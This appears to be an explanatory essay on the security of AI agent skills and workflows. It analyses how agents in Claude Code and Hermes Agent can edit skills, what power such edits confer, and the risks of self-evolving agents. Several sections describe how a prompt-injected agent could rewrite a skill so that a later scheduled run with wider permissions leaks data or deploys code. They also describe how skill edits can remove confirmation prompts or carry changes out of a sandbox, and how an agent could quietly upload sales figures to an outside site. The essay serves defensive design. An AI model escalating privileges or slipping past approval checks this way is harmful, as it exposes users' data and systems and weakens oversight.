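# Keeping AI Agent Skills from Changing Other Skills and Workflows

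## What are agent skills and workflows, and who can change them?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a file editor, over many steps. Since late 2025 people have extended agents with *skills*, which are stored packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill is usually a folder of files, and most agents can write files. So an agent running one skill may be able to change another, and the changed skill may later run somewhere with more permissions than the agent had when it made the change. Computer security has dealt with similar problems for decades, and much of its vocabulary applies here.

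The model only produces text. When it needs to open a file, it writes a request for a tool, and the ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, carries out the request and returns the result. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* makes the same distinction. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, is the harness for the model Claude. Anthropic's *Glossary* lists file access, shell execution and permission checks among the things the harness supplies. Security rules are more reliable in the harness, which enforces them whatever the model writes, than in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow.

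### One skill, from file to action

The only file a skill needs is one called SKILL.md. Here is an invented example, for a company that sends round a sales summary every week:

```
---
name: weekly-report
description: Builds the weekly sales summary from a spreadsheet.
  Use when someone asks for this week's sales figures.
---

1. Run scripts/totals.py on the spreadsheet the user names.
2. Write one page on the totals. Point out any region
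   that fell by more than a tenth.
3. Save the page in the team's reports folder.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the current definition of the format, requires only the name and description. Optional fields include the licence, the software the skill depends on and, experimentally, a list of tools the agent may use without asking. The instructions come after the metadata and can take any format. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. In the example, `totals.py` would sit in a subfolder next to SKILL.md.

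Agents load a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context (the text the model works from). Each skill's entry takes up about 100 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If a user then asks for this week's sales figures, the model matches the request to a skill's description and loads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md. It loads scripts and reference files last, and only if the task needs them. In Claude Code, a user can also start a skill directly by typing its name.

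Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced the format, works through a skill for PDF files. Claude reads the main file, opens a second file about forms because the task involves one, and can run a Python script that extracts the form's fields. Neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the model's context. This saves tokens, but it also means that the model may run a script it has never read, so it could easily miss a change somebody made to `totals.py`.

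By default, a skill does not reduce a session's permissions. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual page for Claude Code, explains that every tool normally remains callable while a skill is active, under the session's ordinary permission settings. A session that can push code to a company's repository without asking anyone can still do so while using a skill to add up sales figures. Skill authors can withdraw tools with an optional field. They can also embed shell commands in the text of SKILL.md, which the harness checks against the permission rules and normally runs before the model sees any of the skill's text.

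### Where the format came from

Anthropic released skills on October 16, 2025. According to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), it developed them while working on Claude Code, which handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedures that real business tasks depend on. Within weeks of the release, developers had published thousands of skills and written loaders for other agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic made the format an open standard on December 18, 2025. On October 22, 2026, it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. In the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones wrote that a steering committee drawn from several companies would guide the standard.

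By the time of the transfer, more than 70 agent platforms supported skills, and people had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Security guidance has developed more slowly. The launch post recommended installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others first, especially their scripts, dependencies and instructions to contact outside servers. A year later, guidance for people who write and install skills was still only an item on the roadmap Anthropic proposed to the foundation.

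### Workflows

A *workflow* is a stored sequence of skills or tool calls that runs on request, on a schedule or after an event, though products use the word differently. In Claude Code, a workflow is a JavaScript program, which Claude usually writes. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a model using a skill reads the instructions and chooses each next step, whereas a workflow's program fixes the order of the steps and passes results between them, sometimes across hundreds of agents. A user who likes how a run went can save its program and start it by name later.

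GitHub, the code-hosting service, has "agentic workflows" that look much more like skills. Each is a text file whose header sets when the workflow runs, what permissions it has and what it may write. The body contains plain-language instructions for the agent.

Many stored tasks also start without a person. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that can start on a timer, on a call from another program, or on an event such as a new pull request (a proposed change to a code repository), and one task can combine all three triggers. Suppose the sales company schedules its report for Monday at 6 a.m. Each run in Anthropic's cloud begins as a fresh session, so a task that calls `weekly-report` will use whatever version of the skill is in place that Monday, probably with nobody watching.

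### Why plain-language instructions count as code

Step 3 of the example is an English sentence, but it works like a line of code because it determines where the agent saves a file. If someone changes the destination to a public folder, the agent will probably publish the company's sales figures, even if no script in the skill has changed. GitHub treats its workflow files like source code. The author compiles the text file into an automation file and commits both to the repository.

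A skill is less reliable than a program. A program does the same thing on each run, given the same inputs, whereas a model may skip an instruction, misread it or refuse to follow it. Anthropic's manual advises skill authors who need a rule to hold every time to move it out of the skill and into a *hook*, a handler that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point. This unreliability gives some protection against a harmful edit, but not much, since the model could follow the edited instruction any time somebody uses the skill.

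SKILL.md therefore needs access controls at least as strict as those on the scripts beside it. If a harness blocks writes to `totals.py` but leaves SKILL.md open, anyone who can write to SKILL.md can bypass the protected script by replacing step 1 with an instruction to run something else.

### Running a skill and managing it

None of the six metadata fields in the Agent Skills specification controls who may change a skill. The harness and the operating system determine that, and working out who may make changes requires distinguishing two permissions. An *execution right* is permission to run a skill or workflow unchanged. A *management right* is permission to change which skills and workflows exist, what they do, or when they are available to run.

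Claude Code offers fairly fine control over who can run a skill. By default, both the user and the model can start any skill. An author can reserve a skill for the user, which Anthropic recommends for workflows with side effects, so that the model doesn't, for example, deploy software just because the code looks ready. An author can also reserve a skill for the model, and a user can allow or deny particular skills in the permission settings. Someone with only an execution right over `weekly-report` can run it to get a sales summary but can't change how it works.

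Management covers a wider range of acts:

| Act | What it changes | How it happens in Claude Code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Create | Adds a skill or workflow | Someone writes a SKILL.md in a skills folder, or saves the program from a workflow run |
| Edit | What an existing one does | Someone changes its files, or asks Claude to |
| Install | Brings in other people's work | Someone installs a plugin, a bundle that can contain skills and workflows |
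| Enable | Whether a skill is available, and to whom | Someone changes a setting, or turns the skill on for their account |
| Schedule | When a task runs without a request | Someone creates or updates a scheduled task |
| Delete | Removes it | Someone deletes the folder or uninstalls the plugin |

These acts are less separate in practice than they look in a table. Creating a skill can amount to editing one, because of how Claude Code resolves names. If a project contains a skill called `code-review`, it replaces the built-in command of that name. A user's personal skill takes precedence over a project skill with the same name, and an organisation's skill over both. A person who may only add skills, and never touch existing ones, can therefore still change what happens when a colleague types a familiar command. (For saved workflows the order is different: the project's version runs ahead of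 the personal one.)

Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up most edits without a restart. Instructions already in the conversation stay the same, but the next use of the skill loads the new text.

Some commands can both run and manage tasks. Anthropic's `/schedule`, for example, lets a user create, list, change or immediately start scheduled tasks. This is convenient for the tasks' owner, but if a permission covers the whole command, anyone allowed to start a task can also change it.

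### Who holds management rights

Skills that an administrator places in a managed folder load for everyone on the organisation's machines. Administrators can also restrict skills to those that come through plugins. Ordinary users have a personal folder, and each project has a project folder. Project skills travel with the code repository, so anyone who can commit to the repository can add, edit or remove skills that all their colleagues' agents will load. Even a company that has thought carefully about who can deploy its software might never have considered who can edit the deployment skill.

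The agent itself may have these rights too. An agent that can edit a report can use the same file editor to change SKILL.md, unless the harness or the operating system blocks it. Sometimes this is intended. Anthropic invites users in its manual to have Claude edit their saved workflows, and in the 2025 launch post it said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

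Finally, one skill can create or replace another. Claude Code comes with a skill called `/verify`, which builds and runs a user's application to check that a code change works, and which runs only when a user asks for it. If it has no recorded steps for starting the application, it works them out and saves them as a new skill in the project. If the new skill is saved at the top level of the repository, it replaces the built-in `/verify`. In later sessions that start with that skill in place, Claude Code by default instructs the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. This applies only if the model has permission to start the skill and nobody has turned those instructions off.

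This documented feature is useful, but it means that a skill a user started once, by hand, leaves behind a file that the agent will run unprompted in later sessions. Once the file is committed, the agent will also run it for anyone else who works in the repository. Whether that is safe depends on the file's contents.

### Terms from computer security

*Ambient authority* means permissions that any code in a session can use simply because it runs there. For example, the script `totals.py` only needs to read one spreadsheet. If the session can also delete the company's backups, the script can delete them too unless something else blocks it, even though nobody decided to give it that permission.

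A *confused deputy* is a program whose caller can get it to misuse permissions that the caller doesn't have. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records, although the user had no permission to write to that file. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but it had no way to determine whose permission the compiler was using for that write. Hardy proposed that callers pass a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write debugging output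 with the user's permission and statistics with its own.

Agents are unusually vulnerable to this kind of confusion. The compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, but an agent receives its user's requests, its skills' instructions and the contents of web pages all as text, and has to work out from that text which parts to act on. *Prompt injection* is text in a web page or other material that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The person who wrote it doesn't need an account on the system, as long as the agent reads the text while it has permissions worth misusing.

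*Privilege escalation* means gaining the power to do something that one's permissions should have prevented. Skills can allow this to happen after a delay. Suppose an agent that has no access to the sales data, but can write to the folder containing `weekly-report`, reads a hostile web page. The agent can do little harm directly in that session. But if it edits the skill, the edit will remain after the session closes, and the scheduled run on Monday morning, which has access to the sales data, will load it.

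## Why is the right to change a skill more dangerous than the right to run it?

The agent that edits `weekly-report` gains control over a session that can access the sales data, which for most purposes is as good as having access itself. Someone who can only run a skill gets the effects its author wrote into it, while someone who can change it can get any effect that the sessions running it have permission for. Those permissions are usually much wider than the skill's task requires. An assessment of what a skill can do therefore has to count both its own permissions and those of everything it can change.

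### Effective authority

The *effective authority* of a component, such as a skill or a workflow, is everything it can bring about, including through other components that it can change. Write $P(p)$ for the permissions that a component $p$ runs with, and $W(p)$ for the set of components whose code or instructions $p$ can write. The effective authority $E(p)$ is then the smallest set that satisfies

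$$E(p) = P(p) \cup \bigcup_{q \in W(p)} E(q)$$

$E(p)$ contains $p$'s own permissions and the effective authority of every component that $p$ can write. The right-hand side uses $E(q)$ rather than $P(q)$ because changes can chain. If A can write B and B can write C, then A can edit B so that B edits C. A thereby gains C's permissions without direct write access to C.

The word "smallest" matters when components can edit each other. If A and B can each edit the other, the equation only requires $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ to be equal and to include both sets of permissions. Adding permission to deploy software to both would still satisfy the equation, even if neither skill can deploy anything. Taking the smallest set excludes such unsupported permissions.

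$E(p)$ is easy to compute if the list of components is fixed. The computation starts with $p$, adds everything $p$ can write, then everything those components can write, and so on until nothing new turns up. $E(p)$ is the combined permissions of all the components collected this way.

Getting the inputs right is harder. $P(p)$ has to be the permissions of the sessions where $p$ runs, which may be far wider than the tools its author lists in the metadata. That list doesn't restrict the skill. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared such lists with the contents of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Only 770 skills listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill's files could do.

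$W(p)$ has to include indirect ways of changing what runs, such as creating a skill that takes precedence over an existing one with the same name. This also works in Hermes Agent, which is made by the AI company Nous Research and can write its own skills. According to the company's *Skills System*, a new skill in the agent's local folder takes precedence over a skill of the same name in a shared folder, in both conversations and scheduled jobs.

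$E(p)$ describes a worst case, because an edit has no effect if nobody runs the edited skill or if the model refuses to follow it. A person deciding whether to grant write access usually can't predict either, so I expect the worst case to be the more useful number.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agent has three skills:

- Skill A reads web pages and writes files in a workspace. The company uses it to research competitors.
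- Skill B reads customer records and sends email. As written, it looks up one customer and emails that customer a renewal reminder.
- Skill C deploys the company's software to production.

A nightly workflow runs B and then C. Assume for now that the harness gives each skill only the permissions listed here, for a total of five.

| What A can change | What A can bring about | Permissions |
| :- | :- | :- |
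| Nothing | Read the web, write workspace files | 2 |
| Skill B | The same, plus read customer records and send email | 4 |
| Skills B and C | The same, plus deploy to production | 5 |
| Only the workflow | Read the web, write workspace files, and have B and C run as written, with inputs, order and timing of A's choosing | 2, plus limited use of B and C |

Write access to B takes A from two permissions to four, which are more dangerous together than separately. A reads text that strangers wrote, while B has private data and a way to send it out, so being able to change B gives A access to all three. This combination is known as the "lethal trifecta", and Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that had it. Their search would not have found A or B, because neither has all three on its own, and a scanner that examined skills one at a time could pass both.

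If A can edit only the workflow, it can choose which customers B runs on and how often, but it can't change B or C themselves. Customers might get twenty reminders at 3 a.m., but their records stay where they are.

How much A gains from the workflow depends on what B accepts as input. If B took the recipient's address from the workflow instead of looking it up, A could make B send one customer's details to any address, much as the user of Hardy's compiler could name any file for its output. The order of steps can matter in the same way. If C relies on an earlier step to check that the software passed its tests, A can move C ahead of that step.

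It also depends on what a workflow file can contain. The last row of the table assumes a format that can only call existing skills. Someone who can edit one of Claude Code's workflow programs can also give new instructions to the agents it directs, which is much closer to write access to a skill.

The assumption of separate permissions also understates the risk, because Claude Code doesn't separate them by default. If the nightly workflow runs B and C in one session with ambient authority, B's scripts can also deploy to production, so write access to B alone gives A all five permissions.

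Even the first row may be too optimistic. If A's workspace is the repository that holds the project's skills, and the skills folder is unprotected, A's ordinary permission to write files includes write access to B and C. A then has all five permissions, although nobody decided to give it any management right.

Many skills have the file-writing ability this would take. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of file writing in 31% of the skills they examined, and of shell access, which usually allows file writing too, in half. These figures are estimates that a language model inferred from each skill's files, and the study's lead authors work for the company that makes the scanner. The figures also don't measure how many of those skills could write to a skills folder, since that depends on the harness.

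### The same pattern in cloud accounts

Administrators of cloud accounts face the same problem. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a *policy* is a document that lists permitted actions, and a *role* is an identity with policies attached, which a person or program can act under. The `CreatePolicyVersion` permission lets its holder write a new version of a policy. The monitoring and security software company Datadog warns that a user with this permission for all resources can rewrite any policy in the account, including those attached to highly privileged roles.

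If the policy applies to the user who edits it, the user can grant themselves new permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud*, which sorts AWS escalation routes into five types, classes this as "self-escalation". In terms of the formula, the user can write $P(p)$ directly. An agent that can edit its harness's permission settings can do the same, as some disclosed flaws in coding agents show.

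The `PassRole` permission works less directly. AWS describes it as a way to delegate permissions to a service. A user configures a resource, such as a virtual server, with a role, and the service then acts with that role. The security firm Bishop Fox gives the example of a user who can pass any role and start virtual servers. Permission to start servers looks harmless by itself, as does permission to pass a role without a resource to pass it to, but a user with both can start a server with a privileged role and use the server to do whatever the role allows.

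For skills, the nearest equivalent is the right to decide where a skill runs. If A can't write to B or C but can add itself to the nightly session that holds the deployment credentials, it gets those credentials without changing anyone else's skill. AWS has a close parallel. According to Prowler's *Ensure IAM policies does not allow privilege escalation*, a user who can pass a role and define a data pipeline can have the pipeline run any commands they choose with the role's permissions, once or at regular intervals.

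Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* lists 21 methods for getting from a low-privilege account to full administrator, so checking permissions one at a time for dangerous ones is unlikely to be enough. An administrator has to work out what each permission lets its holder change, and what the changed thing can do. AWS helps by requiring a separate permission to pass a role, which lets an administrator limit which roles a user may pass. Kubernetes and GitHub have rules that block some escalations of this kind.

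### Is there a general test for leaks?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can determine, for every system of permissions, whether a given right could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it.

Their model is a table with a row for each *subject*, such as a running program, and a column for each *object*, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects are objects too, so one program can have rights over another. Only a fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a sequence of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. A right *leaks* if a command adds it to a cell that didn't have it before. The starting table is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can make it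 leak.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in it becomes a right that the subject has over itself. A right of ownership links each subject to the next, and when the machine moves onto fresh tape, a command creates a new subject. Harrison and colleagues arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can determine, for every system of permissions, whether a right will leak.

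The result depends heavily on which systems one allows:

| Systems covered | Can an algorithm decide whether a right leaks? |
| :- | :- |
| Any system in the model | No |
| Systems in which no command creates anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case |
| Systems in which each command performs a single operation | Yes |

Harrison and colleagues thought single-operation systems were too restricted to be of much practical interest. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of how hard these systems are to analyze.

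We can still analyse the company with three skills. Its components and write permissions are fixed, so the search for $E(A)$ visits each component at most once and then stops. The search is also much easier than the PSPACE-complete case because it only adds permissions, and each step depends on a single write permission. In the 1976 model, commands can delete rights and require several rights at once, so the order of commands matters.

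The theorem becomes more relevant when agents create new skills, because the list of components can then grow without limit. A particular system of this kind may still be analysable, since Harrison and colleagues said explicitly that their result does not rule out proofs about individual systems and restricted classes. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed to decide security grows only in proportion to the system's size.

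A designer can therefore choose rules that keep the question easy to answer, such as never letting a new skill run with a permission its creator lacks. The creator then gains no effective authority, however many skills it creates.

The owner of a file can always give away access to it, so a naive test would find a leak in almost any useful system. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing trusted subjects from the table before running the test. For skills, that means leaving out the people whose job is to maintain B and C, and checking what everyone and everything else can reach. An agent should stay in the test even if a trusted person started it, since it may follow instructions from a web page that person has never seen.

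### Does changing a skill really add power?

Hermes Agent can scan the skills it writes for dangerous content, but the scan is off by default. According to a comment in a June 2026 copy of *Skill Manager Tool*, the part of its source code that creates and edits skills, the agent can already run the same code through its terminal with no check, so "the scan adds friction without meaningful security". By that reasoning, write access to skills would add no danger if the agent already has a shell.

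That argument is about one scanner and is narrower than the claim that skills never add power. Pandey and colleagues accept part of the broader claim, writing that installing a skill "grants no privilege the session did not already hold". But they also point out that an installed skill can direct the agent persistently, without anyone confirming each action.

The objection assumes that every skill that $p$ can write runs only with permissions $p$ already has. If so, $E(p)$ equals $P(p)$ and the objection is correct. Whether the assumption holds depends on where the edited skill runs and for whom.

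The right to change a skill is most clearly the more dangerous one when other people use the skill. Hermes Agent can load skills from a shared team folder, and Nous Research warns in its skills manual that listing a folder as external doesn't protect it from writes. If the agent's process can write there, the agent can change the team's skills in place. A colleague's agent will then run the edited skill with the colleague's files and credentials, which the first agent can't reach from its own terminal.

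The same user may also have sessions with different permissions. In Hermes Agent, a skill can declare that it needs a secret, such as a password for an outside service. Once the user supplies it, the harness passes it to the environment where the skill's scripts run. An agent that can edit those scripts but can't load the skill can use the edit to get the secret. If the agent can load the skill in its current session, the edit gives it no new access to the secret, and the objection holds.

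When Hermes Agent runs commands in certain sandbox containers, it skips its checks for dangerous commands because the container is supposed to protect the user's machine. But Nous Research explains that with two of these services, Modal and Daytona, the harness copies changed skills back to the user's machine when the session ends. An agent that can't directly harm the user's machine from inside the sandbox can therefore leave behind a skill that a later session runs outside it.

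A change to a skill can create risk in later sessions even when their permissions are the same. If the agent copies an instruction from a hostile web page into a skill, later sessions will present it to the model as part of a trusted procedure rather than as text from an untrusted page. Hermes Agent also lets users choose skills to load in full at the start of every new session, so an edit to one of those enters the model's context even without a relevant request.

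Running on a schedule can make an edited skill more dangerous in some ways and less in others. Scheduled runs may have credentials that an ordinary session lacks, and usually nobody is there to notice odd behaviour. But according to Nous Research's *Security*, scheduled jobs block commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, unless the user has changed that setting. An edited skill could therefore have less freedom in a scheduled run than in a conversation, where a user can approve those commands.

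A user's earlier approvals weaken this protection. If a user chooses "always" for a type of command, Hermes Agent saves that approval and applies it in future sessions. Some saved approvals also cover scheduled jobs. The agent could use the same approval directly from its terminal, so the approval alone doesn't show that editing a skill gives the agent more power. The edit does give it more power if it stays in place until the user grants a new approval, or if it reaches a colleague who has approved more types of command.

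Approvals written into a skill are a stronger counterexample. In Claude Code, someone who can edit a skill's list of pre-approved tools may be able to remove a confirmation prompt that the same command would trigger in the terminal. Pandey and colleagues found that 304 of the 770 skills with such a list already included tools they didn't seem to need. Someone could misuse those extra tools by changing only the skill's instructions.

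The premise that the terminal has "no gate" is also too strong for Hermes Agent's current defaults. Outside containers, the harness checks commands against the list of dangerous patterns, and a second model decides whether to allow a matching command, block it or ask the user. Skill writes need no approval by default, but that alone doesn't show that the right to change a skill is more dangerous than the right to run it, because a command from an edited skill normally has to pass the same check when it runs.

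The objection does hold when one person uses the agent, every session has the same permissions and approvals, nothing runs on a schedule, and the agent can already run any command without asking. In that setup, an edit to a skill adds persistence but no new permissions, and scanning skills while ignoring the terminal would achieve little. Persistence is still a concern because closing the session doesn't undo the edit.

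Nous Research's configuration manual gives a different reason for leaving the scanner off: it raised too many false alarms about legitimate work. That is a reasonable complaint about a scanner, but it doesn't address whether edits add power. Users who want more control can have Hermes Agent hold every skill write until they approve it.

They can also pin a skill, but according to *Skill Manager Tool*, a pin only prevents the agent from deleting the skill, not from editing it. That makes sense as protection against losing work. As a security measure, it would block the less dangerous action, because A can gain all of B's permissions by editing B but none by deleting it.

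## How do agents write and revise their own skills?

Hermes Agent edits skills without waiting for a user to ask. It is a *self-evolving agent*, meaning that it saves what it learns from experience as skills and uses them in later tasks. Such an agent can't work without permission to manage at least some skills, and it does much of its writing in the background, so it matters which skills it can change and what material it uses to change them.

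### The loop, step by step

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, describe the basic loop for coding agents. Given a task, the agent retrieves the stored skills most similar to it, decides whether to reuse one or write a new one, and stores anything new for later tasks. Some systems also check whether the task succeeded before they store anything. Untrusted material can get in at every step:

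| Step | What happens | How untrusted material can become trusted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Retrieve | The agent loads stored skills that resemble the task | A stranger may have written the skill, or an earlier session may have copied a stranger's text into it |
| Act | The agent works on the task with its tools | Web pages, documents and error messages enter the context, and the model may follow them |
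| Judge | A test, a second model or the agent itself decides whether the attempt worked | The judge may read the same material, and it usually checks for success, not safety |
| Distil | A model turns the record of the attempt into general instructions or code | Something the agent merely read can come out as an instruction, with no note of its source |
| Store | The harness saves the result in the library | The text now has the standing of an installed skill |
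| Retrieve later | Another session loads the skill | The model treats it as an established procedure, possibly with wider permissions |

Suppose an agent is preparing the weekly sales report and can't open the spreadsheet. It finds a forum post that recommends a free conversion website, uploads the file there and finishes the report. If the agent then adds the upload step to its `weekly-report` skill, the sales figures will go to that website every Monday. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could also cause it.

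A success check wouldn't catch the problem, because the report came out fine. Wu and colleagues describe writing and storing skills as the unguarded part of the loop, and note that earlier security research focused on which skills an agent retrieves and whether it uses them.

### Voyager, the origin of the design

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's current situation and writes a short program to carry it out, and each program that works becomes a skill.

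To find relevant skills, Voyager uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It compares the embedding of its current plan with the embeddings of the stored programs' descriptions, and puts the five closest programs into GPT-4's prompt. After running the new program that GPT-4 writes, Voyager gives GPT-4 the game's messages and any errors. A second GPT-4, the critic, decides whether the task succeeded and suggests fixes if it didn't. If the critic approves, Voyager stores the program. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task.

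Wang and colleagues tested the library by putting the character in a new world with an empty inventory and giving Voyager four new tasks, three times each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it. The average number of prompting rounds for each task ranged from 18 to 21 with the library and from 26 to 36 without it. The library made almost no difference for simple wooden and stone tools, which Voyager could make quickly anyway. The samples are small, but they suggest that stored skills save work on harder tasks.

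When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of different items Voyager discovered fell by 73%. But the critic also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. An error like this only makes Voyager try again. Approving a faulty program is worse, because later programs can build on it and inherit its faults.

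Still, a faulty skill in Voyager can't do much damage. Every program controls the same character in the same game, so no program gains permissions by changing another. Hermes Agent uses a similar loop, but its skills can act on people's files and accounts.

### How Hermes Agent writes skills

Hermes Agent changes skills with a tool called `skill_manage`, which can create or delete a skill, patch a passage or replace the whole SKILL.md, and add or remove supporting files. Nous Research writes in its manual, "The agent can modify or delete any skill." The main exception is that pinned skills can't be deleted.

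The system prompt contains an instruction to record any workflow that seems worth repeating. In practice, that covers procedures with several steps, solutions the agent found after hitting errors, and corrections from the user. A user can also type `/learn` and point the agent at a folder, a web page or the current conversation. If the user chooses a web page, this one command can turn a stranger's text into a stored procedure.

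According to the manual, skills should contain "lessons, not logs". A skill should state a general rule and the reason for it, and leave out dates, quoted chat and the story of what went wrong. This keeps skills short and readable, but it also removes most of the details that would show a reader that a rule came from a forum post.

In CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the tester asked Hermes Agent, running a model on a laptop, to fix a script that trained a simple statistical model on messy data. The request didn't mention skills, but after fixing the script in 14 tool calls, the agent saved a skill for cleaning data. It reported 100% accuracy, but the original script scored the statistical model on its own training data, so that figure may mean little. An agent that takes such a score as proof of success could store a poor method along with a useful one.

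### The review after a turn

Hermes Agent's harness counts the steps since the agent last changed a skill and starts a review when the count reaches a set interval, so a skill can be saved even if the model didn't save one while working. According to *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the review is a complete second agent turn of up to 16 iterations that runs in the background and writes through `skill_manage`. No test has to pass first, so the judging step depends on how the reviewing model interprets the record.

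The review can revise any skill it learns from. Nous Research's *Curator*, the manual page on skill maintenance, lists hand-written, bundled, installed, external and pinned skills among those the review may patch or rewrite. The page's reason is that a lesson should go into the skill that governs the task, whoever wrote that skill. This is sensible if the lesson is right, but it means a company can write a skill by hand, review it carefully and pin it, and still find that the agent has changed it after a conversation about something else.

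The review seems able to modify more skills than it once could. In August 2026, *Practice Makes Unsafe* described guards that stopped the review from modifying pinned or bundled skills. The current manual explicitly allows it to modify both. By default, the review's changes take effect without anyone seeing them first.

Once an installed skill has been edited, Hermes Agent treats it as locally modified, and ordinary updates stop overwriting it. This protects useful changes, but the user also stops receiving the original author's corrections, including any security fixes, until someone forces an update.

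### The curator

An agent that keeps saving skills soon has dozens of near-duplicates. Hermes Agent clears them out with a maintenance process called the *curator*. It runs when at least a week has passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. By default, it marks skills as stale after 14 days without use and archives them after 30. The curator never deletes archived skills, and users can restore them.

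An optional second phase uses a model to patch skills and merge overlapping ones under broader headings. CodeCut did a dry run after adding three overlapping skills by hand, and the curator proposed merging all three into the data-cleaning skill the agent had written earlier. Nous Research leaves this phase off by default because of its cost and the broad changes it makes to the library.

The rights of these processes differ considerably:

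| Process | What it may edit | What it may archive or delete |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent in a conversation | Any skill | Any skill that isn't pinned |
| Review after a turn | Any skill | Curator-managed skills that aren't pinned |
| Curator, first phase | Nothing | Unused curator-managed skills, except those that are pinned or that a scheduled job uses |
| Curator, optional merging | Curator-managed skills, with an instruction to leave pinned ones alone | The same |

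"Curator-managed" skills are mostly those that the after-turn review created. The curator doesn't touch skills that are hand-written, written by the agent at a user's request, downloaded from online hubs, or part of a project. It can archive unused bundled skills if the user allows it, and a user can put some other skills under its management with a command. These limits mainly prevent the loss of skills people want to keep. The after-turn review matters more for changes to what a skill does, because it is on by default and can edit any skill in the library.

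If the curator merges a skill that a scheduled job uses, it also updates the job to point to the merged version. The job keeps working, but it now loads instructions that its owner didn't choose.

Hermes Agent keeps a ledger of changes made through `skill_manage`, the curator and the user's own commands. Each entry records who made the change and what the files contained before and after, and a user can reverse a single edit. This is an advantage over plain files, but it only helps once someone notices a problem. The ledger doesn't block changes, even when the harness fails to write an entry. An edit the agent makes directly from its terminal would presumably leave no entry.

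Other systems rely more on testing. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that revises or regenerates a skill when it fails automatically generated tests, merges overlapping skills, and drops skills that keep failing or go unused. These tests can show that a skill works, but they don't show that it is safe unless they also cover safety.

### What do users gain?

People rarely write down a procedure after solving a problem, so an agent that does can save them from explaining it again. The evidence is mixed on whether Hermes Agent's notes improve its later work.

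*MerchantBench* (2026) had Hermes Agent run a simulated online shop with eight models. The agent wrote at least one skill in 17 of 24 runs, and 17 of the 18 skills were later used at least once. The agent patched some of them 20 times in a single run. The revisions ranged from careful edits that cited evidence to disorganised and duplicate additions. These counts show that the agent writes, uses and revises skills as intended, but not that the skills earned the shop more money.

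*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested the benefit more directly by giving agents tasks they had already seen and comparing Hermes Agent with a version that kept nothing between tasks. Hermes Agent loaded a stored skill on at least 174 of 175 repeated tasks at every effort level, but keeping skills and memory neither measurably helped nor hurt on those tasks. At the lowest effort level, the agent retrieved notes that named the exact task in 46 cases. It solved 52% of these tasks and 81% of the rest. The notes may not have caused the difference, since the agent might have kept more of them on hard tasks.

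The skills did change how the agent worked. At low effort, it called its code tool 2.7 times per task, compared with 15.4 times without stored material. This is a security concern because it suggests that a skill's contents can reliably influence behaviour even when they don't improve performance.

In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, curated skills and the tools that came with them raised Hermes Agent's score by 32.5 percentage points. This gain includes the effect of the tools as well as the instructions, and someone had already selected and checked the skills. I would therefore treat it as evidence that good skills help, but only as weak evidence for letting an agent write them unsupervised.

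### Skills made for self-modification

Some people publish skills whose stated purpose is to change the agent. *modify-self* (2026), Gen Agent Trust Hub's security audit of a skill by that name, lists the skill's targets as the agent's own code, personality, skills and scheduled jobs, along with operating system files. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill high risk, but the findings rest largely on the skill's own description, so they don't establish that anyone had used it to cause harm. Still, a skill that worked as described would have effective authority over nearly everything on the machine.

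Another listing, SkillsMP's *Hermes Self-Reflection & Self-Improvement*, describes a skill that Hermes Agent uses to review its performance and update its prompts, skills and configuration. One of its inputs is the output of another skill that runs as a scheduled job. Anyone who can influence that job's output may therefore be able to influence the edits, even without write access to the skills.

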